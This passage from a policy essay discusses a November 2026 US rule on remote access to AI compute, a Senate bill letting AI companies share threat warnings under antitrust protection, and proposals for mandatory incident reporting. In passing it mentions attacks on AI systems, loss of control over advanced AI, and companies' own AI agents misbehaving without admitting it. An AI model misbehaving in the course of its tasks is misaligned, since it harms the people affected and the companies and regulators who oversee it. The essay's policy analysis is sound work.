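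The American rule of November 2026 introduces customer checks for a narrower purpose. It should prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule is stricter than the one for cash in two respects. It extends beyond the direct customer to cover cases where that customer trains a model for a restricted company. It also gives suppliers a reason to ask questions, whereas a teller in 1989 could normally accept a smurf's word that the cash was his own. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers count as knowing about a prohibited use if they are aware that it is highly probable. Katten adds that if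 a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Such checks probably wouldn't find the tout. His 1,200 agents would need far fewer than 760 chips, because one chip can serve many agents. A threshold low enough to include him would also include many students, programmers and small businesses, who would have to identify themselves to rent an ordinary amount of computing power. He could still stay below it by dividing his agents among several providers. Customer checks for compute are therefore more useful for finding large training projects than people who divide small tasks among agents.

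### Letting AI companies warn one another

The closest American proposal to section 314(b) for AI companies is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. It was introduced on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage* lists the risks the bill covers, including foreign theft and distillation of models, attacks on AI systems, AI-enabled weapons and loss of control over advanced AI. The bill would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover the tout's purchases.

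The bill also deals with a different legal risk from Section 314(b), which protects a bank if a customer sues it for sharing information about them. The bill's stated purpose is to settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about AI risks. An industry supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes it as building on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported on efforts to renew that Act, which Congress had extended only to 11 December 2026.

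Supporters of the new bill think legal risk gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies can coordinate safely, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026).

Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest AI companies.

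The officials seem to have the better argument about warnings on particular accounts. In a 2014 policy statement, the antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, unlike sharing prices or business plans. A warning about an internet address used by fraudulent accounts should count as that kind of technical information. An agreement to slow the development of AI would be much harder to defend, and the statement doesn't settle whether companies could make one.

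Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't reward a company for sending a warning, and it would do even less to make a company admit that its own agents had misbehaved. Requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government could help with both problems. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a business group had called for mandatory incident reporting and that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill to expand it.

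A duty to report, like Singapore's plan for banks, could produce many poor reports. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by limiting the duty to serious incidents and letting customers find out about mistaken reports and challenge them.
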